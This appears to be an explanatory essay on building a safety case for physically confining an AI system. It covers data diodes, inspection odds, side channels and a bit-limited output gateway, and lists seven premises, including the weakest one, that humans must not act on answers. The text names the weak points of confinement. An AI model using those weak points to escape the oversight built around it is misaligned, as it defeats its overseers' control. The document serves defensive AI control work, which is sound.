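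In aviation and nuclear power, engineers write a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, with evidence for each step. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It treats full safety cases as a long-term aim, because new behaviour can emerge at each level of AI capability. A safety case for confinement can be more exact, since its premises concern cables, power supplies and people, and it has to hold whatever the AI does.

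The evidence for those premises has to be kept current in different ways. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* divides the equipment of a monitored data centre into what people should watch continuously, what they should inspect by random sample, and what they should never trust. In the worked design, people should watch the entrance and the cabling continuously and never trust the AI's servers.

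Random samples are less suitable for a boundary this small. If a fraction p of the devices have a flaw, the chance that n random inspections find at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one device in a hundred is flawed, ten inspections have less than a 10% chance of finding a flawed one. Treaty inspectors have to accept odds like these because they have thousands of racks to check, but a developer with two diodes and a handful of cables can check them all.

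The claim to establish is that, if the network sends the same things in two runs, it observes the same things in both, whatever the AI does. It rests on seven premises:

1. The policy lists every machine, service and person in contact with the AI's side. The evidence is inspection.
2. Apart from the outer diode, no cable or radio link joins the AI's side to the network. The evidence is inspection, with configuration analysis for any shared switches.
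3. At least one of the two diodes carries nothing backwards. The evidence is inspection and measurement.
4. No device with a network connection can detect the AI's use of power, or its radio, sound, magnetic fields or heat. The evidence is measurement, which can set an upper limit but can't establish zero.
5. The AI's answers reach the user only through the gateway, which releases at most b bits in total, counting their timing. The evidence is the kernel's proof and its assumptions, together with a separate proof of the gateway's code.
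6. (Weakest) Nobody who has seen the AI's answers lets them affect anything on the network, including the choice of what to import next. The evidence is rules and supervision.
7. Nothing in premises 1 to 5 changes after the checks. The evidence is continuous monitoring of the room and its cabling.

Premise 6 is the weakest because it becomes false as soon as somebody uses an answer in the outside world, which is usually why the developer asked for it. Premise 5 covers that case. If premise 6 fails but the others hold, the AI can send at most b bits through its answers, and the developer can choose b before the AI starts work.
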